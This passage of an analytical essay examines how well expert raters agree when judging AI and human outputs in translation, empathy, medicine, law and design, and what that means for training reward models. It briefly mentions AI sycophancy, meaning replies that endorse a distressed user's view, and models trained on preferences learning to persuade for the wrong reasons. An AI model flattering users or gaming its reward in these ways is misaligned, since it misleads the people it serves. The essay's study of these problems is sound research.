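Two groups of designers judged different aspects of typography. One judged whether the requested text appeared and was spelled correctly, and pairs of its members agreed about 61% of the time. The other judged how well the lettering was chosen and spaced, and pairs agreed about 56% of the time. Agreement was lowest on colour harmony, at about 55%. These differences are small, and the groups contained different people, but the results suggest that experts agree more on what they can check.

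Research on empathy shows the same pattern more clearly. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three communication experts judged 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. People wrote the replies, so this is evidence about the experts and not about AI outputs. All three experts answered the same questions about each conversation, on scales of three to seven points.

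The researchers used weighted kappa, which treats a near miss as partial agreement. The median kappa across 21 questions was 0.58, but agreement varied widely from question to question.

| What the experts judged | Median weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Practical advice or help | 0.77 |
| Attempts to explore the person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 |
| Questions that encourage the person to say more | 0.69 |
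| Paraphrasing that demonstrates understanding | 0.43 |
| Whether the reply communicates understanding | 0.29 |

Deciding whether a reply communicates understanding takes more interpretation than identifying a question or a piece of advice, which an expert can point to in the text. The experts had little or no training in the scales, so Kumar and colleagues regard the experts' agreement as a lower bound on what trained experts could reach.

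Experts who agree with each other can still disagree with the people receiving support. Some of those people rated the replies themselves, and on six of the nine questions they answered, crowd workers' ratings matched theirs better than the experts' did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. The crowd workers and the people receiving support may both have rated generously, which would make their judgments look more alike than they were.

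*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) examines AI responses to distressed posts on Reddit. Two clinically trained raters judged how much 60 responses by GPT-5.6 soothed the user, reframed the situation or endorsed the user's view of it. Their agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsement. These figures are imprecise because the sample is small, and the 95% interval for endorsement runs from 0.04 to 0.64.

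Endorsement is hard to judge because a warm reply can accept someone's feelings without accepting their account of who was to blame. The low kappa is probably not due to endorsement being rare, since the researchers deliberately included responses with a lot of it.

Untrained raters had even more trouble recognising endorsement. Their majority vote missed 12 of the 30 instances that both experts had marked. They also found responses written in the style of a friend about as helpful as those in a therapist's style, although the friend-style responses endorsed the user's view more often. A developer worried about sycophancy therefore has good reason to hire experts to identify endorsement, even though the experts agreed less on this than on any other judgement.

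### Missing information and unclear rules

In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical chatbots, physicians answer a narrower question, whether a response meets a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed 60,896 such judgements by 186 physicians. Two physicians judged most cases, and up to five judged a few. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

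The physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, but they answered "met" 77% of the time, so they would agree on about 65% by chance. Kappa is therefore roughly 0.37, close to the average of 0.35 among the translators in Yan and colleagues' study.

According to Borgohain and Mariathas, the HealthBench paper reports 55% to 75% agreement between physicians. HealthBench's main measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". *ClinConsensus* (2026), which also uses macro-F1, notes that it is less affected than raw agreement when one answer is much more common. On HealthBench, physicians' macro-F1 ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across subjects, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 as an automatic evaluator.

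One might expect physicians to disagree most where medicine itself is uncertain. They didn't. A separate panel of physicians had labelled some of the users' questions by the kind of uncertainty involved:

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians may agree that a good answer to an open medical question acknowledges the uncertainty. If the question leaves out something important, they have to guess what the user needs, and they may guess differently. Translators given a news article but no client are in a similar position. But missing information is far from a full explanation, since these labels account for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

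Clearer rules can also raise agreement. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) classified political texts written by people. Their Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.27 on one task, which concerned an adversary's domestic politics. They then wrote clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. When they classified the same texts again, alpha rose to 0.64.

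That is a much larger improvement than any new instructions produced among translators. Some of it may come from practice, because the same three people had seen the texts before and had developed the new rules. The task was also a yes-or-no question, so a single rule could settle many similar texts, whereas a rule about "1 inch" in German settles little else in a translation.

An unclear scale can produce low agreement even on fairly factual questions. The designers in *TASTE* also rated each image as having no, minor or major hallucinations, meaning elements that departed from the prompt. Alpha was only 0.14 to 0.17, slightly lower than for their preferences. Individual designers called between 3% and 26% of images major failures, but most of the disagreement was over whether a departure was minor or didn't count. Translators also often disagree about whether a small flaw is an error.

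### Clear cases and close ones

Nakamura and colleagues also recruited five political scientists with doctorates for two of their tasks, two who specialised in climate security and three in fiscal policy. Each classified 20 texts, the ten on which 13 language models had agreed most and the ten on which the models had agreed least. The specialists gave the same answer 93% of the time on the first ten and 60% on the second. These percentages are not corrected for chance.

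Twenty texts per task is a small sample, but the three authors' agreement fell by the same amount on the same texts. The specialists' knowledge therefore didn't resolve the difficult cases. A developer could use disagreement between models to predict which items will divide experts, and collect more expert judgements on those items.

OpenAI's *GDPval* shows how the gap in quality between two outputs affects agreement. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals from 44 occupations compare AI work with work by another professional, without telling them which was which. The public part of the test has 220 tasks, and in the main results three experts judged each piece of AI work. A comparison took over an hour on average.

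Two experts scored 70.8% on agreement, with full credit when they reached the same verdict, half when only one of them called a tie, and none when they chose opposite winners. Experts choosing at random would score 50% if there were no ties and about 56% if all three verdicts were equally common.

Experts agreed more often when the AI work came from weaker models. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute this to that work being easier to tell from the professional's. Some of the increase is automatic, because if a model loses nine comparisons in ten, two experts who picked the professional's work at random 90% of the time would still agree on 82% of comparisons. Borgohain and Mariathas likewise found that physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad responses and disagreed about those in between. However, they measured quality by the same physicians' verdicts, so the result is partly circular.

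Agreement among translators also fell as translation systems improved. If this holds across professions, developers will find it harder to get consistent preferences as their models' outputs get better and closer in quality.

### The same expert, months later

*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) covers nine experts, three in language technology and six from the IT industry, who scored AI-generated business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. The paper gives no figure for agreement between experts, but experts scored some proposals again after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point.

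The study doesn't report how many scores this covers, and eight would be enough to produce those percentages. Requiring exact matches is also a strict test, since no score changed by more than one point. Still, the result resembles Kocmi and colleagues' finding that translators marked different errors two months later. Similarly, Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists who examined the same breast biopsy twice repeated a diagnosis of atypia, a borderline category, only 53% of the time.

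Lin and colleagues also asked the experts to describe how they assigned scores, then adjusted a small language model to imitate each expert, with and without this description. Adding the description made the model less accurate for seven of the nine experts. The experts may not score the way they say they do. They gave the descriptions after scoring, so they may also have described standards they adopted later. Or the model may have been too small to use the descriptions well.

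### Where translation is unusual

The table compares how often two experts prefer the same output. The last column corrects for agreement by chance, assuming that experts choose each output about half the time.

| Experts and what they compared | Two experts agree | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Translators, translations scored by marking errors (*Beyond Prompts*) | 75.3% | 0.51 |
| Experts with advanced degrees, AI research reports (Lv and colleagues) | 71.4% | 0.43 |
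| Professionals in 44 occupations, AI and human work (Patwardhan and colleagues) | 70.8%, with half credit | 0.42 at most |
| Translators, translations by a person and GPT-4 (Yan and colleagues) | 62% | 0.24 |
| Lawyers, legal answers (Yang and colleagues) | 55–66%, estimated | 0.1–0.3 |
| Designers, AI images (*TASTE*) | 57.6% | 0.15 |

The order of the professions means little, because the quality gap between the compared outputs varied from study to study. But translators' agreement is well within the range, so low agreement on preferences is not peculiar to translation. *TASTE* also cites an alpha of 0.25 among 20 designers who compared app and web interfaces, almost the same as the 0.24 that Song and colleagues found for translators' plain preferences.

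In other fields, experts agree most when they can check a visible feature, apply an explicit rule or compare outputs of very different quality. They agree least on matters of taste, on what a reply conveys to someone else, and on outputs of similar quality. Translation raters have a source text to check against and written rules to apply, yet they often disagree about whether a translation contains an error at all.

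One reason is probably that translators have to find the errors themselves. Physicians using HealthBench and lawyers with a rubric know what to look for, while an MQM rater has to search the whole text for any kind of fault and so has many more chances to miss something. The low span F1 scores in translation therefore have no real equivalent in the other studies.

Differences in strictness also seem to matter more in translation than in HealthBench, where consistent differences between physicians explain only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Freitag and colleagues' harshest Chinese–English rater gave nearly twice as many penalty points as the mildest. A physician who can answer only "met" or "not met" has less room to be harsh than a translator who decides how many errors to mark and how severe each one is.

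Nobody had the lawyers or designers review each other's verdicts, as Riley and colleagues did with translators' error marks, so the lawyers' and designers' agreement figures could reflect haste as much as different standards.

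## Whether expert raters settle what a good output is

Developers often hire experts because they can't write down what they want from a model. Nobody has a complete definition of a good translation or a good legal brief, but a competent translator or lawyer can usually say which of two is better. A reward model trained on enough of these choices may learn the standard behind them. The experts' labels would then take the place of a written definition, which would solve the specification problem.

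### Who relies on experts to set the standard

Developers and data suppliers tend to assume, more often than they say, that expert raters settle what a good output is. Brendan Foody, who runs Mercor, a company that hires experts to train AI models, comes close to saying it in an October 2025 interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*. In many areas of law, he says, nobody has written down the right way to approach a problem, and it exists "more in the heads of experts". A model can learn it only if lawyers turn it into data.

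Foody mostly wants experts to write rubrics, but the interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, points out that Kant thought taste was exactly what a rubric can't capture. Foody answers that people with taste could instead choose between pairs of responses until the model has learned their preferences. This is the best version of the claim, because experts may be able to show by their choices what they can't put into words.

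*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studies "fuzzy" tasks such as writing stories, where no program can check the answer. It assumes that experts can still judge a small number of outputs well, and it treats the expert's score as the true measure of quality. In the experiments, a strong language model stands in for the expert, so the results can't show whether human experts are that reliable.

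When the researchers trained a smaller model directly on the expert's scores, its stories gained 39 points out of 100. With further training, the model's outputs collapsed into a narrow range, and the researchers had to decide for themselves when to stop. A rater who scores one story at a time can't penalise a model for writing much the same story every time. So even with a single expert and no disagreement between raters, the scores left out the variety the researchers wanted.

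OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* implies that experts settle what a good output is only where they agree. The guide, which covers a service the company is winding down, tells developers to check first whether qualified experts independently reach the same answers. If they don't, the task may be too ambiguous and need rewording.

The suppliers also concede that others must make some of the decisions. Cowen mentions studies in which people often preferred AI-written poems that readers with "taste" considered worse. Foody replies that researchers and product leaders at the AI companies have to decide how to balance the two preferences. He also sees no correct answer to whether a model should follow a consensus or a few top experts. In an interview with Every (2026), Edwin Chen, whose company Surge AI also supplies expert data, says that the people in charge of a product choose what it optimises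 for. He was discussing whether chatbots should maximise the time people spend on them, which experts in translation or law could not settle by labelling outputs.

### What professionals notice that others don't

There is good evidence that experts add something. In the 2021 study by Freitag and colleagues, professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation in both language pairs, without knowing which was which. WMT's official ranking for English–German correlated only weakly with the professionals' ranking, and placed one of the three human translations last out of ten. For Chinese–English, the correlation was negative. WMT's ranking for that pair included only one human translation and placed it last, behind eight machine systems.

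These comparisons exaggerate the difference between professionals and crowd workers. Researchers and translators produced WMT's English–German ratings. Crowd workers produced the Chinese–English ratings, but they compared each translation with a human reference translation instead of the Chinese source, so they may have marked down good translations that were worded differently. The negative correlation is also entirely due to that one human translation. Among the eight machine systems alone, the correlation is weakly positive, at about 0.3.

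The same study includes a fairer test, in which crowd workers and professionals graded the same translations on the same 0-to-6 scale. A separate group of professionals marked errors with MQM. The table shows how many pairs of systems two groups ranked in opposite orders. It leaves out one pair of Chinese–English systems that the professionals graded equally.

| Groups compared | English–German | Chinese–English |
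|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers and professionals, both grading from 0 to 6 | 3 of 45 | 17 of 44 |
| Professionals grading from 0 to 6 and professionals using MQM | 1 of 45 | 0 of 44 |

The crowd workers nearly matched the professionals in English–German. In Chinese–English, they ranked a machine system first and one of the two human translations seventh. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, because the crowd's average grades for all ten systems were within 0.28 points of each other, and each segment had only one crowd rating but three professional ones.

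The second row is the stronger evidence for expertise. The professionals who graded from 0 to 6 agreed poorly with each other on single segments, especially in Chinese–English. Yet they ranked the systems almost identically to the MQM group, which was made up of different people and used a different method. Experts can therefore share knowledge about quality even when their individual labels often conflict.

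The standards raters share may partly be a convention of their profession, however, and they don't always match how professionals translate. In the Chinese–English data, raters penalised human translations for added material more than four times as heavily as machine translations (0.110 points per segment against 0.025), and they also penalised human translations more for omissions. Freitag and colleagues suggest that human translators sometimes give up some accuracy to make a text read better. Some of the additions and omissions may be mistakes, but if others are deliberate, translators are choosing to do things that raters mark as errors. A model trained on translators' work would then have a slightly different target from one trained on raters' marks.

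### Choices that the marks leave open

Even if experts agreed on every error, somebody would still have to decide how much each one counts. In the 2021 study, Freitag and colleagues, rather than the expert raters, chose the five-point penalty for a major error. They compared several penalties by repeatedly sampling the data to see how much the ranking of systems changed. A penalty of 5 gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and distinguishing the systems, although the MQM standard at the time recommended 10. Both properties are useful in a benchmark, but neither measures how much a major error harms a reader.

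Experts influenced other parts of the scheme. Translators with MQM experience helped adapt the categories, and Freitag and colleagues defend the tiny penalty for minor punctuation errors partly by noting that professionals tend to treat them as insignificant.

The five-point penalty makes little difference to the ranking of systems, which is what it was designed for. In a rough recalculation of the English–German scores with a penalty of either 1 or 10, the three human translations stay at the top and the same machine system stays at the bottom. Only systems with nearly equal scores change places. But the penalty can easily decide a comparison between two individual translations, so it matters much more when a developer converts MQM scores into preference labels.

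The missing "critical" level raises a similar problem, because even an excellent translator can't say whether an error is critical without knowing the purpose of the text. Freitag and colleagues dropped the level partly because its definition often depends on how people will use the text. In their 2024 paper on MQM scoring, Lommel and colleagues define a critical error as one that makes the whole text unfit for its purpose or risks serious harm, and note that many companies reject a translation that contains even one.

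The 2014 study by Lommel and colleagues states that translation quality is always relative to the specifications of a particular job. A clumsy and inaccurate instant translation may be good enough if it lets someone complete a task. In the 2024 paper's examples, a client who orders legal translation might accept 5 penalty points per 1,000 words, while one who needs technical help written by users for other users might accept 28. A text with 10 points per 1,000 words would fail the first client's test but pass the second's.

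Clients can also give some error categories more weight than others. Suppose one translation has a single minor accuracy error and another a single minor style error. With equal weights, they tie. If a law firm doubles the weight of accuracy, the second translation wins, and if an advertising agency doubles the weight of style, the first wins. Even if the raters agreed completely about both errors, the preference would still depend on the client.

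A buyer's overall judgement may not fit any fixed penalty per error. A large buyer of translations told Lommel and colleagues that one major error might be enough to fail a single page, but that a seven-page sample should fail at three or four, not seven. A formula that adds up errors and divides by length can't reproduce both judgements.

An experienced expert can often fill in what the instructions leave out. A legal translator knows what law firms usually want, and may know it better than the developer. But this works only when the purpose is clear and the developer has found the right kind of expert. For poetry, Foody would look beyond formally trained poets for people whose writing is popular with readers, but a developer who recruits this way has chosen popularity as a standard before anyone labels a poem.

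### What one rule did for Egyptian Arabic

Human raters' alpha exceeded 0.90 on the Egyptian Arabic translations in WMT's 2025 data because the instructions required them to give 0 to any translation in the wrong variety, in this case Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used across the Arab world. Almaghout and colleagues estimate that this applied to about 60% of the translations. Without that rule, raters might have disagreed about how to score them.

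The rule was easy to follow because a native speaker can recognise the variety at once, and because raters didn't have to decide how much an accurate meaning should make up for the wrong variety. The case shows that an explicit rule about a visible feature can produce very high agreement in a task where agreement is usually low.

It doesn't show that the raters agreed about quality in any other respect. Suppose two raters both give 0 to 60 translations out of 100. They give the other 40 an average of 80 points, but have no agreement at all about which of these are better, so that each rater's scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 15. The average squared difference between their scores for the same translation is 180. Between two scores drawn at random from the whole set, it is about 3,250. Alpha is then

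$$1 - \frac{180}{3250} \approx 0.94$$

The raters could therefore reach an alpha above 0.90 even if they agreed only on which translations are in the wrong variety of Arabic. To find out whether they agree on anything else, researchers would have to calculate alpha separately for the translations in Egyptian Arabic.

The agreement also can't show that the rule is right. The rule gives an accurate translation into Standard Arabic the same score as gibberish, because the scale reserves 0 to 5 for nonsense unrelated to the source. This might suit a client who wants film dialogue to sound Egyptian, but it is harder to defend for a news article, since Egyptians usually read the news in Standard Arabic. The raters were following their instructions, and careful raters would presumably also have followed an instruction to ignore which variety of Arabic a translation used.

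The rule also gives two translations into Standard Arabic the same score of 0 even if one is accurate and the other garbled, so a reward model trained on these scores can't learn from that pair which one conveys the meaning better.

### Which remedies suit which disagreements

To reduce disagreement after their 2014 study, Lommel and colleagues merged some categories that weren't worth separating, added detail to others, and wrote a decision tree to help raters choose between similar ones. These changes make the instructions clearer, but they can't help a rater who doesn't notice an error. Lommel and colleagues expected some disagreement to remain because they consider it inherent in judging translations.

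The table matches four causes of disagreement with the remedies most likely to help.

| Why the raters disagree | Example | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| One of them missed an error | A rater overlooks a missing "not" | Training, more time, a second look, a rubric that lists what to check |
| The instructions are unclear | "1 inch" could become "1 Zoll" or "2.54 cm" | A clearer rule, and training in how to use it |
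| They have different standards | One prefers a natural translation, the other a more accurate one | A stated purpose, then separate models for any difference that remains |
| The outputs are almost equally good | Two accurate translations differ by a synonym | Allowing ties |

Missed errors are the best reason to train raters and give them more time, because translators often acknowledge an error they missed once someone points it out. In their 2024 paper, Lommel and colleagues say that training and continuous checks on raters' work raise agreement over time. A rubric can also alert raters to a likely error, but only if its author thought of it. Training a separate model for each rater would make the problem worse, because a model trained only on a careless rater's labels would learn to miss the same errors.

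Clearer rules can settle a question such as how to translate "1 inch", even if experts would never have agreed on it by themselves, but whoever writes the rule then decides the answer. This does little harm when either answer is acceptable and the developer only wants consistency. When the choice affects readers, as with Egyptian Arabic, the developer needs a reason for the rule other than getting experts to agree.

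Training can hide differences in raters' standards. If a company trains all its raters to put accuracy first, their labels will agree more often, but the company has chosen the standard, and the raters may still think it is wrong. It is usually better to start by telling raters what the text is for. Two translators who disagree about a stiff but accurate version of a news article might agree if they knew it was going into a court file. If they still disagree, they probably have a lasting disagreement about what makes a good translation.

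A developer can then train a separate model for each standard and choose between them for each client or user. This requires a record of who gave each label, and each model has fewer labels to learn from. In the Conversations with Tyler interview, Foody similarly expects models to learn the artistic tastes of many periods and draw on whichever ones suit the user. That seems reasonable for poems, but it is less suitable where users can't judge the result themselves. For example, a patient might prefer the smoother of two leaflets without knowing that it gives the wrong dosage.

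When two outputs are almost equally good, there is little to correct in raters' disagreement. A rule to choose the shorter output when unsure could raise agreement, but it would also teach a reward model that shorter is better. Letting raters call a tie is safer. Asking how strongly they prefer an output also helps identify near-ties. If two raters choose different outputs but both call the difference slight, the outputs are probably almost equally good. If each rater calls their own choice much better, they have different standards or one of them has missed something.

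A developer could sort disputed comparisons roughly as follows:

1. Show each rater the errors that the other marked, and ask whether they accept them. Include a few false errors, because some raters accept almost anything.
2. If the raters still disagree, ask how each of them understood the instructions, and rewrite any instruction that they read differently.
3. Tell them who will read the text and why, then ask for a new verdict.
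4. If they still choose different outputs, ask how large the difference is.

This takes far longer than collecting another label, so it makes sense only for a sample. But the developer would learn from it whether to spend the rest of the budget on training, on better instructions or on labels from people with different standards.

### Agreement on a narrower question

Developers can also raise agreement by asking narrower questions. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* advises them to rewrite the prompt, add context or split the task into clearer parts until experts agree. Adding context, such as who will read a translation, can bring the question closer to the one that matters. Splitting the task may move it further away, because experts would agree almost perfectly on whether every number in a translation matches the source, but a translation can get all the numbers right and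 still be unreadable. Someone also has to decide how much each part counts, which is the same problem as setting the penalty for a major error.

Data suppliers disagree about how much of expert judgement a list of criteria can capture. Scale AI's *Rubrics as Rewards* argues that a model trained on preferences can learn to be persuasive for the wrong reasons, whereas explicit criteria help it learn why a response is good. Foody (2025), in *Welcome to The Era of Evals*, accepts that experts often support several valid opinions, and presents rubrics as a way to learn from them. Weights & Biases' *The Startup Powering the Data Behind AGI*, a description of a podcast episode with Chen, says that agreement between raters fails as a measure on complex tasks such as poetry and maths, and that meeting a checklist doesn't make a poem great. Scale AI and Foody's and Chen's companies all sell training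 data, so they have a commercial interest in the answer.

In their 2024 paper, Lommel and colleagues treat low agreement on small samples as a legitimate result rather than a defect, because language is ambiguous and readers can interpret the same sentence differently. This is a good reason not to force agreement when both readings are defensible. But raters can also disagree because one of them made a mistake, such as overlooking a missing "not", and ambiguity doesn't excuse that.

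A narrow question is enough when it covers what the developer needs. OpenAI's examples of suitable tasks include making a diagnosis from a patient's history and published guidelines, and finding the relevant passages in case law. For broader tasks, the developer can ask other experts, or the clients themselves, to compare whole outputs, then check whether the outputs they prefer also get higher narrow scores. Rubric scores did badly on a similar check in Yang and colleagues' study of lawyers.
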